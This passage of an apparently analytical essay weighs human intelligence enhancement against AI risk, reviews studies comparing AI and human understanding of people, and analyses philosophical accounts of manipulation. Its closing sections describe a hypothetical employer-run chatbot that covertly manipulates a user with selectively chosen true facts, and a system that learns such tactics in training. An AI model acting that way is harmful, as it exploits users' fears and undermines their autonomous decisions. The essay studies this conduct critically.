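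His shortest argument applies the reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord (2006) devised in *The Reversal Test* to detect a bias towards keeping things as they are. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and others with a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60 per cent of the first group and 58 per cent of the second preferred to keep their own arrangement. Only about 6 per cent of each group chose what the other had.

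Bostrom and Ord suspect that the same bias affects opinions about enhancement. They would ask people who think raising human intelligence would do harm whether lowering it would do good. Most people say no, which implies that human intelligence is already at or near the best level. That would be a surprising coincidence, so people who believe it need to give a reason. In a passage quoted on LessWrong, Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often give one.

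In Benson-Tilsen's version, making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI, and the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the safest, so raising it would probably help. The first claim is doubtful. If everyone's IQ fell by 15 points, the share of people above 145 on today's scale would drop from about one in 740 to one in 32,000, and AI research would probably slow down dramatically. Bostrom and Ord asked whether lowering intelligence would be bad overall, and it would be, because medicine and much else would suffer too. But it could still reduce the danger from AI, which is what Benson-Tilsen wants to do.

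He gives another possible answer to the test in his companion post. Laws, schools and customs have adapted to people of roughly present-day ability. If intelligence rose suddenly, society might not learn to regulate dangerous technology quickly enough, in which case the present level would be safer than a somewhat higher one, at least for a while.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that good outcomes take more thought than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, people trying to build a powerful AI can learn from repeated failures, as long as none is fatal, but people trying to build a safe superintelligence may get only one attempt and must foresee problems that nobody has yet observed. Extra intelligence should therefore help safety more than it helps recklessness. Bostrom told Noema something similar, giving the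 example of engineers who make chips more efficient to extend phone battery life without considering the long-term effects.

The main objection is that more able people would also speed up AI. Suppose developers need 20 more years to build a superintelligence, and alignment researchers need 40 to make one safe. If enhancement doubled the speed of both groups, developers would need 10 years and alignment researchers 20, so the superintelligence would still come first. Raising everyone's IQ by 15 points would increase the number of people above 145 about 17 times, and many of the extra people would probably choose work that offers good pay and interesting puzzles, such as AI development.

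Enhancement might even help AI development more than alignment research. Developers can test many ideas at once, see quickly which ones work and combine the successes. Alignment researchers cannot yet experiment on a superintelligence, and often have to understand one obstacle before they can work on the next. Benson-Tilsen suggests that alignment benefits mainly from a few people of extreme ability, whereas AI development also benefits from many who are merely very good. Lawmakers would gain least, because the people who have to understand the danger and negotiate rules are already adults, and most of them will not be enhanced.

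Benson-Tilsen replies that a society that steers its most able people into dangerous work already has a serious problem, and will need more intelligence to solve it. But enhanced people would start their careers under the old incentives, before they could change them. His argument from foresight is much more convincing if a halt comes first, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, because the extra ability could then go into alignment without boosting the competition equally.

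Benson-Tilsen is also optimistic because enhanced people could create abundance. People say they want superintelligence because it would cure diseases and make everyone richer. If millions of human geniuses were already doing that, the gamble of building superintelligence would be harder to justify. He admits that this effect is presumably not very large, since many developers want money, power or status and would find another excuse. The benefits of enhancement would also arrive decades after the benefits of AI. In the meantime, he notes in the companion post, the prospect of enhancement could make AI companies hurry, because they might fear that enhanced people would replace or stop them.

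Finally, he hopes that more intelligent developers would understand the danger well enough to stop. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* doubts this because millions of people already have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. This is weak evidence, since most people of any ability have other jobs. But the leaders of AI companies are highly intelligent and have heard the warnings, and their intelligence has not been enough to make them stop building AI.

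### Moral enhancement first

Benson-Tilsen's companion post compares greater intelligence without greater wisdom to a three-year-old who suddenly gains the strength of an adult but not the self-control. Carter and Gordon's *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* describes a similar worry, which the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raised in 2008. Persson and Savulescu argued that a small minority of people want to cause destruction on a huge scale, and that causing it is much easier than doing enough good to make up for it. In their view, cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so make the means of destruction easier to get. They concluded that nobody should pursue cognitive enhancement without also pursuing moral enhancement, which would strengthen people's altruism and sense of justice.

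A small minority could be enough to cause mass deaths. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, wants to kill as many people as possible. If only one in 100,000 of them has the ability, probably nobody has both the wish and the means. If enhancement and better technology raise that share to one in 1,000, about eight people do.

The philosopher John Harris replied that people can also do enormous good, as they did by eradicating smallpox. He also objected that moral enhancement could remove the freedom to do wrong, without which doing right would mean less. Elizabeth Fenton argued that scientists would have to learn much more about the brain to improve people's morals, and that the same knowledge could help those who want to do harm. But if scientists stopped this research, she argued, they would never develop the moral enhancement that Persson and Savulescu think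 humanity needs to survive.

J. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon question whether cognitive and moral enhancement are separate. They think Persson and Savulescu treat cognitive enhancement as a way to gain more knowledge, when its real aim is for people to think well. They argue that thinking well requires both practical wisdom, which is knowing how to live well, and theoretical wisdom, which is a deep understanding of important subjects. In one of their examples, Derek memorises sports statistics until he can no longer hold a conversation or make sensible decisions, so he lacks practical wisdom despite knowing a great deal. In another, Matilda gains practical wisdom by following a newspaper columnist's advice on how to live, but she lacks theoretical wisdom because she never asks why any of it is true. Since wisdom is also a moral good, Carter and Gordon argue, anyone who truly aims at cognitive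 enhancement already aims at some moral improvement.

This is a good account of what cognitive enhancement ought to achieve, but companies do not sell enhancements that make people wiser. Embryo screening companies select for scores on intelligence tests, and a child could score very well and still grow up like Derek. So Persson and Savulescu's concern still applies to existing methods.

Their remedy is even less developed than cognitive enhancement. Carter and Gordon's candidates include oxytocin, a hormone that Michael Kosfeld and colleagues linked with trust in 2005, but a larger experiment in 2020 did not reproduce their main result. Even if it had, making the people who supervise AI more trusting would be an odd goal. Moral enhancement also addresses only part of the danger, because kind and conscientious developers could still build a misaligned superintelligence by mistake. It might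 make them more willing to accept a halt that cost them money, but only if they believed the danger was real.

### Who would be enhanced

Bostrom and Ord list other common fears about enhancement, including that it would increase inequality and that enhanced people would oppress everyone else. They also quote Kean Birch's argument that if all parents selected for intelligence, no child would gain an advantage over another. That may be true of competition for university places, but it does not apply to AI, because a researcher doesn't need to be more intelligent than her colleagues to find a flaw in an alignment plan.

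Unequal access is a more serious problem. Nucleus charges $5,999 for its service, and a cycle of IVF typically costs Americans well over $10,000 more. If only rich families or rich countries enhanced their children, some humans might remain in charge of AI while most lost their say. Hsu compares the future public to people today who rely on technology based on quantum physics without understanding it. But people today can vote on how to regulate smartphones and hear from experts who disagree. They would have much less protection if only a small, closely connected group could understand AI.

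Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the public could reasonably fear a power grab by enhanced researchers. They would choose visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and have them work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. Those precautions make sense, but the institution's overseers would still have to supervise people more able than themselves. This problem would be milder than the similar one with AI, because enhanced people would still need food, money and colleagues, and courts could punish them.

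Benson-Tilsen instead assumes that anyone who wants enhancement can have it. He thinks restricting it would be largely unworkable and cause justified conflict. With wide access, the majority who do not want anyone to build dangerous AI would become better at stopping those who try. But he recognises in the companion post that the earliest enhanced people might still form a close community. They might then share blind spots, and the public might trust them too much.

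Wide access to enhancement also increases the number of people able to build AI, while a small programme limits that number but concentrates power. A government could reduce both dangers by enforcing a halt on advanced AI while gradually widening access. The halt would have to last at least 20 years, through several elections, before the first enhanced children could contribute.

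## Whether AI understands people better than people understand each other

Enhancement is supposed to help people understand AI well enough to control it. The influence argument, by contrast, has as its first premise that AI will understand people better than they understand each other. Researchers can already test this premise by giving AI systems many of the tasks psychologists have used for decades to measure how well people understand one another. The answer depends heavily on what counts as understanding.

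### Four ways of understanding a person

Suppose a company offers Ben a job in another city, and he discusses it with his sister Clara over dinner. Clara knows one of Ben's lasting traits, that he worries more than most people. When he goes quiet, she may guess that he is thinking about their father, who lives alone nearby. She may also predict that he will turn the job down. And she may understand his reasons from his point of view, because she remembers how their father coped when their mother left and can imagine what leaving their father would mean to Ben.

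Someone can manage one of these without the others. A recruiter who has never heard of Ben's father might predict Ben's decision more reliably than Clara by using records of 10,000 similar offers. Clara might understand Ben's reasons perfectly and still guess wrong, because the reasons for and against were evenly balanced.

Knowing about people in general can also be enough to do well at these tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy* describes a 1949 empathy test in which two people who had just met rated themselves and each other on six traits, such as self-confidence, and predicted each other's ratings. Someone who believed that Harvard graduates are self-confident could score well with a self-confident Harvard graduate without thinking about that particular person. The psychologist Lee Cronbach pointed out in 1955 that a high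 score might show only that someone had a good picture of the "generalized other".

Language models learn from the writing of millions of people, so one would expect them to be strongest at this general knowledge. Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*. They asked people and AI systems to predict how closely the answers to two personality questions go together, for example whether people who say they love parties also tend to say they take risks. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both now old, and a specialised program all did better than the vast majority of both laypeople and academic experts. Hinton's version of the influence argument requires only this kind of knowledge.

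### How well people read each other's minds

William Ickes, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Arlington, developed the best-known test of how well people read each other's thoughts. He described it in an interview with Bye (2011). Two people talk while a camera records them. Each then watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having a distinct thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Each person then watches it again, and the experimenter stops it at the points their partner chose so they can guess what the partner was thinking or feeling.

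Independent judges compare each guess with what the partner wrote. According to *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, a guess earns 2 points if it has essentially the same content, 1 if it is similar and 0 if it is different. The score is the percentage of possible points. If a woman recorded ten thoughts, her partner could earn up to 20 points. He would score 20 per cent if, for instance, he got two thoughts right and the other eight completely wrong.

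In Ickes's studies of how accurately people infer each other's thoughts, strangers average 20 per cent. Close friends average about 30 per cent, and married couples do as well or slightly better. People who rely only on stereotypes and the general theme of the conversation get about 5 per cent. Ickes never sees scores in the 80s or 90s, and he thinks there may be an upper limit of about 60. The Stanford Encyclopedia article says that people are poor judges of their own mind-reading ability, and that accuracy tends to decline over a long marriage. In the study of couples' conflicts, men averaged 20 per cent for their partners' thoughts, the same as Ickes's strangers.

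Lack of effort explains some of this. Ickes found that women usually did better than men when he reminded them that people expect women to be empathic, but men caught up when he paid them for accuracy. Prejudice also plays a part. Men who abused their wives tended to assume that women constantly have critical and rejecting thoughts about men. They were less accurate than other husbands when they watched a distressed woman describe her marriage to a therapist. An AI system doesn't get tired of listening or need payment to concentrate, though it can learn prejudices from its training data.

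Knowing someone well still helps in judging their feelings. *Everyday Empathic Accuracy in Younger and Older Couples* followed couples in daily life with smartphones, and asked people to judge their partner's feelings even when the partner was somewhere else. When they couldn't see or hear their partner, they had to rely on what they knew about them. Laboratory tests of reading faces and most comparisons between people and AI leave this knowledge out.

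### Judging personality from Facebook Likes

Psychologists usually describe personality with five traits, known as the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious or upset). In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell used data from 86,220 volunteers who had rated themselves on a 100-item questionnaire. A computer model predicted their traits from the pages, films, musicians and other things they had "Liked" on Facebook. Each Like slightly raised or lowered the predicted score for a trait.

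The predictions correlated with the volunteers' self-ratings at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for the judgments of their Facebook friends. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of *r* means that a judge who is asked which of two people scores higher on a trait will be right with probability

½ + arcsin(*r*) / π,

where the arcsine is in radians. The computer would be right about 69 per cent of the time and the friend about 66 per cent, while someone tossing a coin would be right half the time. The computer's advantage is real in such a large sample, but it amounts to three more correct answers in every hundred.

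Parker (2015), in *Michal Kosinski*, reports that the computer needed 10 Likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes, so a typical husband or wife was still slightly ahead.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the friends, who filled in a questionnaire with only 10 items. Short questionnaires are less reliable, which lowers the correlation. If the reliability of the friends' ratings was 0.75, for example, correcting for it would raise their correlation from 0.49 to 0.57, and the computer's lead would disappear. The computer also had training that the friends lacked, on how thousands of other volunteers' Likes related to their self-ratings.

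The computer's judgments predicted drug use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' judgments did, and for some outcomes they beat the volunteers' own personality scores. But Likes can reveal these things directly. If someone Likes a political party's page, a program can infer her politics without understanding her personality.

### Judging personality from what people say

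Newer systems need neither Likes nor special training. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, gave seven commercial language models transcripts of people talking about whatever came to mind or recording short video diaries. The models predicted how each speaker would answer personality questions. Their scores agreed with the speakers' self-ratings about as well as, or better than, ratings by friends and relatives usually do. Averaging the seven models' scores worked best.

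University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind*, a press release about the research, suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. But it acknowledges that the study did not test AI against the judgments of friends or family. Wright and colleagues instead compared their results with levels of agreement from earlier studies of different people. Their study of just over 160 people is good evidence that a language model can learn a surprising amount about someone from a few minutes of speech, but weaker evidence that it understands them better than their family does.

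In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), 108 people made a one-minute recording each day for about two weeks, describing the day's most significant event. Six language models scored these accounts for signs of psychological problems, such as anxiety, withdrawal from others and impulsiveness. Averaged over the whole period, the models' scores correlated with the participants' own reports at 0.42. For any two participants, the models could identify which had more of a particular problem about 64 per cent of the time.

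Other researchers found much weaker results when models had no extra training. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) used interviews with 518 people, averaging nearly 3,000 words each. GPT-5 mini did poorly when they asked it to rate the speakers' personalities. Part of the reason may be that the speakers' self-ratings came from a questionnaire with only two questions per trait, which is a noisy measure. Zhu and colleagues also used one small model, while Wright and colleagues averaged ratings from seven models. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* likewise found that models without extra training agreed least with self-ratings.

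Training made the predictions much more accurate. Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on four-fifths of the interviews and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, its predictions of conscientiousness correlated with self-ratings at 0.72, far above the friends' 0.49 in the Facebook study. But its results for extraversion varied a good deal between runs. The speakers also came from five groups, including firefighters, students and people with multiple sclerosis, and the groups answered different questions. Cronbach's problem may therefore apply here too, because if the groups differed in personality, the model could have scored well partly by recognising that a speaker was a firefighter.

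*Chiron* is a language model trained specifically to measure and predict human behaviour. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five datasets about traits and moods. Chiron's scores correlated with self-reports at 0.39 on average, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for leading general-purpose models. At those correlations, Chiron would correctly rank two people on a trait or mood about 63 per cent of the time, and the other models about 61 per cent.

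Given suitable material, AI judges a person's traits about as well as a friend does and better than a colleague does. It can do this in seconds. The evidence does not show that it is clearly better than a spouse.

### Reading thoughts and feelings

AI does very well on standard tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six language models. A typical question describes a situation and asks what the person in it probably feels, or how best to respond. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people in the studies that originally validated the tests. The researchers also had ChatGPT write new versions, and the 467 participants in follow-up studies found them about as difficult as the originals.

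The people in these questions are fictional, so the right answer is what someone would usually feel in that situation. A person who knew how most people react to losing a job would get a question about it right, but might still misread a friend who was relieved to lose theirs.

In *Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026), volunteers told emotional stories from their own lives on video, and 127 students judged the speakers' emotions from either the videos or transcripts. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini had only the transcripts, but they judged the emotions at least as accurately as the students, including those who watched the videos. This suggests that much of the useful information is in the words, and that people do not use all of it.

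The students were strangers to the storytellers, though, and their task was easier than Ickes's. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* explains that his method requires people to follow how someone's thoughts and feelings change from moment to moment. The method also covers things the person kept to herself. Someone telling a stranger about her divorce will probably make her sadness fairly clear, but in an ordinary conversation she might be wondering whether she left the oven on without mentioning it.

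Tracking how one person changes from day to day is harder for AI than telling people apart. In the study of daily diaries, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.28 when Ringwald and colleagues tested whether the models could track these changes. With a correlation of 0.28, a model would correctly pick which of two days someone was more anxious only about 59 per cent of the time. The models had about 120 words to go on for each day, much less information than a husband would have after spending the evening with his wife.

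AI models are also weak at recognising hidden feelings. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models from 2025 on 480 expert-written items. The best model identified openly shown emotions about 60 per cent of the time in English, but no model got more than 38 per cent right when people were hiding their emotions. In one item, a senior employee dismisses a younger colleague's proposal as immature, and the younger colleague asks whether the senior one has any specific suggestions. Most models labelled the younger colleague's feeling as hurt, while the experts labelled it as dislike or dissatisfaction.

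Some readers might agree with the models on that question, and the low scores may partly reflect debatable answers. But GPT-5 scored 58 per cent on hidden emotions in Chinese and only 32 per cent on the same items in English. If it understood well what people conceal, its score should not depend so much on the language of the test.

AI is therefore better than the average stranger at working out what someone feels from their words. These studies did not include close friends, so it is unknown whether AI can do better than they can. AI is least reliable when people are trying to hide their feelings.

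### Keeping track of what people believe

Understanding someone also means knowing what they believe, especially when they are mistaken. Psychologists call the ability to work out other people's mental states theory of mind. In a classic test for children, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands false beliefs knows that Sally will look in the basket when she returns. *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* describes a study that compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched them on false beliefs and did at least as well on irony and hints, but was worse at recognising when someone had said something tactless by accident.

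Harder tests involve beliefs about beliefs, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. A question about one person's belief is first-order, one about Amy's view of Ben's belief is second-order, and so on. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that many such questions are easier than they look. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watched someone put the cake in the cupboard, and all saw each other watching, then everyone thinks that everyone thinks it is in the cupboard. A model can then answer a fourth-order question correctly by remembering a single event. In one widely used test, only 2.5 per cent of the fourth-order questions needed a separate event for each layer of belief.

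You et al. wrote 1,000 questions without this shortcut. When the models had to answer directly, GPT-6 Sol got 56 per cent right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 37 per cent. People got 33 per cent, though they answered questions on only three stories and could not reread them. At the fourth and fifth orders, people were right about 9 per cent of the time. Four leading models averaged about 60 per cent on these questions when they could reason before answering.

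AI is clearly better than people at keeping track of who thinks what, but memory probably accounts for much of the gap, since the models had the whole story in front of them. Friends also rarely have to work out what Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks. They often have to decide whether Amy believes an apology, and knowing who was in the room isn't enough to tell them.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could use such knowledge to plan. The researchers gave a model control of a small simulated world and a list of beliefs the characters should end up with. For instance, to make a character called Liam wrongly believe that a file is in the office, the model could let him see it there, send him out and then move it. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of the tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than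 the human participants. People were more consistent when the setting of a task changed, say from a hospital to a wedding. The characters simply believed what they saw, which makes them much easier to understand than real people.

### Predicting what one person will choose

Many researchers now use language models to stand in for particular people. They give a model a description of someone, such as her age, job, personality scores and earlier survey answers, and ask how she would answer a new question. If such a "digital twin" worked well enough, a company or political campaign could test an offer on a copy of each customer or voter before making it to the real person.

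Joon Sung Park and colleagues built AI agents from information about roughly 1,000 people, including two-hour interviews. The agents reproduced the people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if a person repeated 80 of her 100 answers, an agent would need to match 68 of the 100 to reach that level.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, show that a high score of this kind can be misleading. Suppose three people rate their support for a fuel tax at 30, 40 and 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who guesses the average, 40, for all three will miss by less than 7 points on average. The guesses appear to be about 93 per cent accurate, yet they do not distinguish between the three people. A study of digital twins therefore has to show that the twins predict people's answers better than the average answer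 does. Ahn and colleagues found six earlier studies that compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none reported this check.

The check covered four large collections of survey and experimental data. In all four, guessing the average answer was more accurate than using the language model's predictions for each individual, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

Accuracy can also understate how well a model distinguishes between people. If the model had predicted 10, 40 and 70 for the three people above, it would have put them in the right order but missed by an average of 13 points. So Ahn and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted each person's difference from the average answer to each question. The predictions accounted for between 1.8 and 10.8 per cent of those differences. When the researchers compared each person's predictions with someone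 else's answers, almost all of the relationship disappeared, so the models had learned something about individuals.

Some of what the models missed was unpredictable, because people change their answers. In one of the collections, more than 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61 per cent of the variation around the average answers was stable, and the rest was noise. The model predicted about 5 per cent of the total variation, so it missed most of the stable part.

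The stable differences were mostly specific to individual questions. For example, someone may give generously to charity but refuse on principle to tip waiters, so a general description of her as generous would wrongly suggest that she tips. The models recovered about 10 per cent of these question-specific differences, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent.

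Giving the models more information helped only a little. With no description of the person, a model predicted 0.1 per cent of the variation in one collection. Basic facts such as age and sex raised this to 2.2 per cent, and a full record of earlier surveys raised it to 4.4 per cent. A simple statistical method predicted 9 per cent from the same records, but it also learned from other people's answers to each question. Training two models on human answers made them worse at predicting these specific differences.

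Other studies of digital twins that Ahn and colleagues cite have similarly weak results. In one with 19 new experiments, the average correlation for each question was about 0.2, so the twins would correctly predict which of two people gave the higher answer about 56 per cent of the time. But in the collection with the repeated questions, the models predicted which policies a person supports far better than they predicted her other answers, which is relevant to concerns about political manipulation.

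Chiron may do better. Ye and colleagues trained and tested it on records of 288,307 people, including 1.4 million decisions or answers. Across 29 types of behaviour, it predicted individual answers with 50.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 39.3 to 41.8 per cent for leading general-purpose models. Ye and colleagues report an improvement of up to 28.4 per cent, which is the relative gain over the weakest of these models. In percentage points, the gain is about 11 over the weakest and about 9 over the strongest. Chiron also outperformed these models on types of behaviour left out of its training.

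But Chiron was compared mainly with other language models, and Ahn and colleagues showed that such models can do worse than the average answer. Chiron might have gained much of its advantage by learning more precisely how people in general answer each question. Its success with new types of behaviour suggests that it learned more than a list of averages, but testing it against the average answer as well would settle the matter.

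So far, AI predicts groups fairly well and individuals poorly, unless it has seen what the individual did in nearly the same situation. This doesn't show that people predict individuals better. Ahn and colleagues compared the models with averages and with people's own earlier answers, and a friend's predictions might also be less accurate than the average. Clara may be confident about whether Ben will take the job, but Ickes's experiments suggest that her confidence is a poor guide to her accuracy.

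### Understanding someone from within

The psychotherapist Carl Rogers wanted therapists to have a kind of understanding that none of these tests measures. In passages that the Stanford Encyclopedia article quotes, he describes entering another person's private world and becoming at home in it, while setting aside one's own values. The therapist senses meanings that the client may barely be aware of, and keeps checking with the client that these impressions are right. The therapist tries to see the client's world as if they were the client, while remembering that they are not.

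*Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that language models scored higher than people on standard tests of cognitive empathy, which is understanding what others think and feel, but significantly lower on affective empathy, which is sharing their feelings. The lower score may reflect little more than how developers trained the models to talk about themselves, because a model's answers about its own feelings are poor evidence of whether it has any.

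It is also unclear how far understanding someone's reasons depends on sharing their feelings. A historian can understand why a medieval monk feared damnation without fearing it herself. Clara's memories help her imagine Ben's guilt, but they could mislead her if he remembers their childhood differently.

Some AI systems can put an unspoken hurt into words. In one conversation that Lv and colleagues analysed, a woman had prepared a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary, but her husband came home late without a gift. She mentioned that he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, a Chinese model, pointed out that he could remember a colleague's occasion but had forgotten the day that mattered most to her. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then offered a list of ways to communicate better.

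Overall, GPT-5 was among the best of the nine models at recognising emotions, but its conversations in Chinese received the lowest ratings. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was much worse at recognising emotions but near the top in conversation. Making people feel understood is evidently a different skill from understanding them, and a good therapist needs both.

A proper test would follow Rogers's method. An AI system and a close friend would each explain why someone made a difficult decision, and that person would say which explanation was more accurate. Since people sometimes invent reasons for their decisions afterwards, the researchers would also have to check whether each explanation predicted what the person did when circumstances changed. Until someone runs such a test, there is little evidence either way on whether AI understands people from within better than their friends do.

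### The trouble with self-report

Nearly all of these studies treat what people say about themselves as the truth. Researchers who study passing thoughts have little choice. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* explains that only the person who had a thought can report it, whereas researchers can also learn about someone's traits from people who know her or from other kinds of measurement.

Suppose a man describes himself as patient, but his wife has spent years watching him shout at other drivers. She rates him as impatient, and a computer that has learned how people like him describe themselves rates him as patient. A study that compares both ratings with his own would count the computer as more accurate, although his wife is right. A system trained on self-ratings may therefore be learning how people see themselves instead of what they are like, though that knowledge could still help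 someone flatter them.

Researchers can get around this by comparing the judgments with other evidence. Ringwald and colleagues found that the models' scores for every kind of problem were related to what trainee psychologists had found in clinical interviews, so the models were detecting more than how participants saw themselves. In the Facebook study, the computer's predictions of drug use and health are better evidence than its agreement with self-ratings, even if some Likes directly revealed the answer. According to the University of Michigan's release, researchers do not yet know whether AI could predict major outcomes, such as success at work or the course of a relationship, better than self-reports do.

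The problem also affects friends' scores, so it does not automatically favour AI. When a friend's rating differs from a woman's own, the friend may be wrong or may have seen something the woman would rather not admit, but both count as errors in the correlation of 0.49.

### Who has the data

Most experiments also give people and AI very different information. In the Facebook study, the friends knew the volunteers personally, while the computer had only the volunteers' Likes. In the study of emotional stories, the models had a transcript, while some of the students had the full video. These comparisons are useful because they reflect the information people and AI might have in real life, but they do not show which is better at using the same evidence.

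In ordinary life, whether AI or other people understand someone better depends on the person. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night may have told it things that nobody else knows, and her phone may hold ten years of messages, purchases and journeys, more than any friend could remember. A man who rarely goes online gives an AI system little information, though his neighbours may know him well. Parker reports that Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell expected people to remain better at judging traits that leave no digital traces or depend on subtle thinking.

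More data will not always produce a better model of a person. In the study by Ahn and colleagues, long records helped the models only a little. The records may have contained little that was relevant to the questions, or the models may have failed to use what was there. The most informative record was the person's own earlier answers, and companies have many records of that kind. A shop that knows what a woman bought the last five times a product was on sale can probably predict her next purchase better than her sister can, even if it knows nothing about her personality.

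The biggest difference may be how many people an AI system can know. A person can know perhaps a few dozen others well, and getting to know each of them takes years. A company with a billion users could have an AI system assess them all, and even if it were no better than a friend, it would know every user as well as a friend does. Friends also usually know each other about equally well, whereas a customer knows almost nothing about the system that is predicting her or what its owner wants.

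## When understanding a person becomes a means of manipulation

Someone who understands a person well can use that knowledge to help them or to exploit them. Suppose Ben, who has the job offer in another city, asks a chatbot whether to accept it. His current employer runs the chatbot and wants him to stay. The chatbot has worked out from his messages that he fears leaving his father alone. It gives him accurate figures on how often older people who live alone fall at home, and how long some of them wait for help. It doesn't mention that the new employer would let him work from his father's house two days a week, and Ben turns the job down.

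Everything the chatbot told Ben was true, and he made the decision himself. Most people would still feel that it had taken advantage of him, but philosophers disagree about why.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) uses "persuasion" for any influence meant to change what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and it succeeds only if they hold up when the listener examines them. Coercion works by removing options. A robber who demands money at gunpoint leaves the victim's reasoning intact and relies on her to see that handing over the money is her only acceptable choice. A deceiver tries to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false.

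The chatbot did not coerce Ben, since he could still have taken the job. It is less clear whether it deceived him. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell her about real recent crashes. If the chatbot chose the figures about falls to make Ben greatly overestimate the danger to his father, and it succeeded, it deceived him with true statements. But if Ben had previously underestimated the danger, the figures corrected his belief, and the complaint against the chatbot must be something other than deception.

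The influence on Ben may have been manipulative because it was hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Ben's case fits this definition well, because he didn't know what his employer wanted from the chatbot or that the chatbot had picked the figures to suit his fear.

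But some manipulation is open, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives guilt trips as an example. A chatbot that asked Ben how he could abandon his father after all his father had done for him would not be hiding its method. Carroll and colleagues would say that a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if he accepts it and coerced if he does not. Neither word fits someone who gives in to a guilt trip, because he could have refused without suffering anything worse than guilt.

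Another view, from Akbulut and colleagues, is that a manipulator bypasses a person's ability to reason, either by exploiting biases or by misrepresenting information. That covers the guilt trip. It also covers Ben's case if the figures exploited a tendency to give vivid dangers too much weight, or if leaving out the two days a week misrepresented his choice. But fear is not always a flaw in someone's reasoning. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic pictures of the harm done by smoking, which give most smokers no new information but don't seem clearly manipulative. To apply this view to Ben, someone would have to decide how much fear was reasonable.

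In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk looks instead at how the manipulator chose the method. He argues that manipulators do not choose their method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. Ben's sister Clara might show him the same figures because she thinks he has overlooked something important, and she would stop if she learned that their father wore an alarm. The chatbot would go on using them for as long as they kept Ben in his job. On this view the chatbot manipulates Ben and Clara does not, even though they tell him the same thing. Klenk used to call this indifference to whether the victim has good reasons "carelessness". *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that he dropped the word because it suggested lazy people, when many manipulators plan with great care.

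Klenk's view counts a lot of ordinary advertising as manipulation, since companies choose a jingle because it sticks in the mind, and some readers will think the view is too broad. But it is relatively easy to apply to AI, because developers know what they trained a system to maximise, whereas nobody can observe whether a message bypassed Ben's reasoning.

### Whether manipulation needs intent

If the employer told the chatbot to exploit Ben's fear, someone plainly intended to manipulate him. But suppose the employer trained the system only to keep staff from leaving, and the system learned by trial and error that mentioning elderly parents worked.

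Carroll and colleagues analyse such cases in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the system's reward during training. It has intent, whether or not it is conscious, if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. They argue that a definition of manipulation that requires intent would be hard to enforce, because researchers have no agreed way to measure intent in AI. Without that requirement, though, the definition could include a system that once produced a harmful message at random while trying things out.

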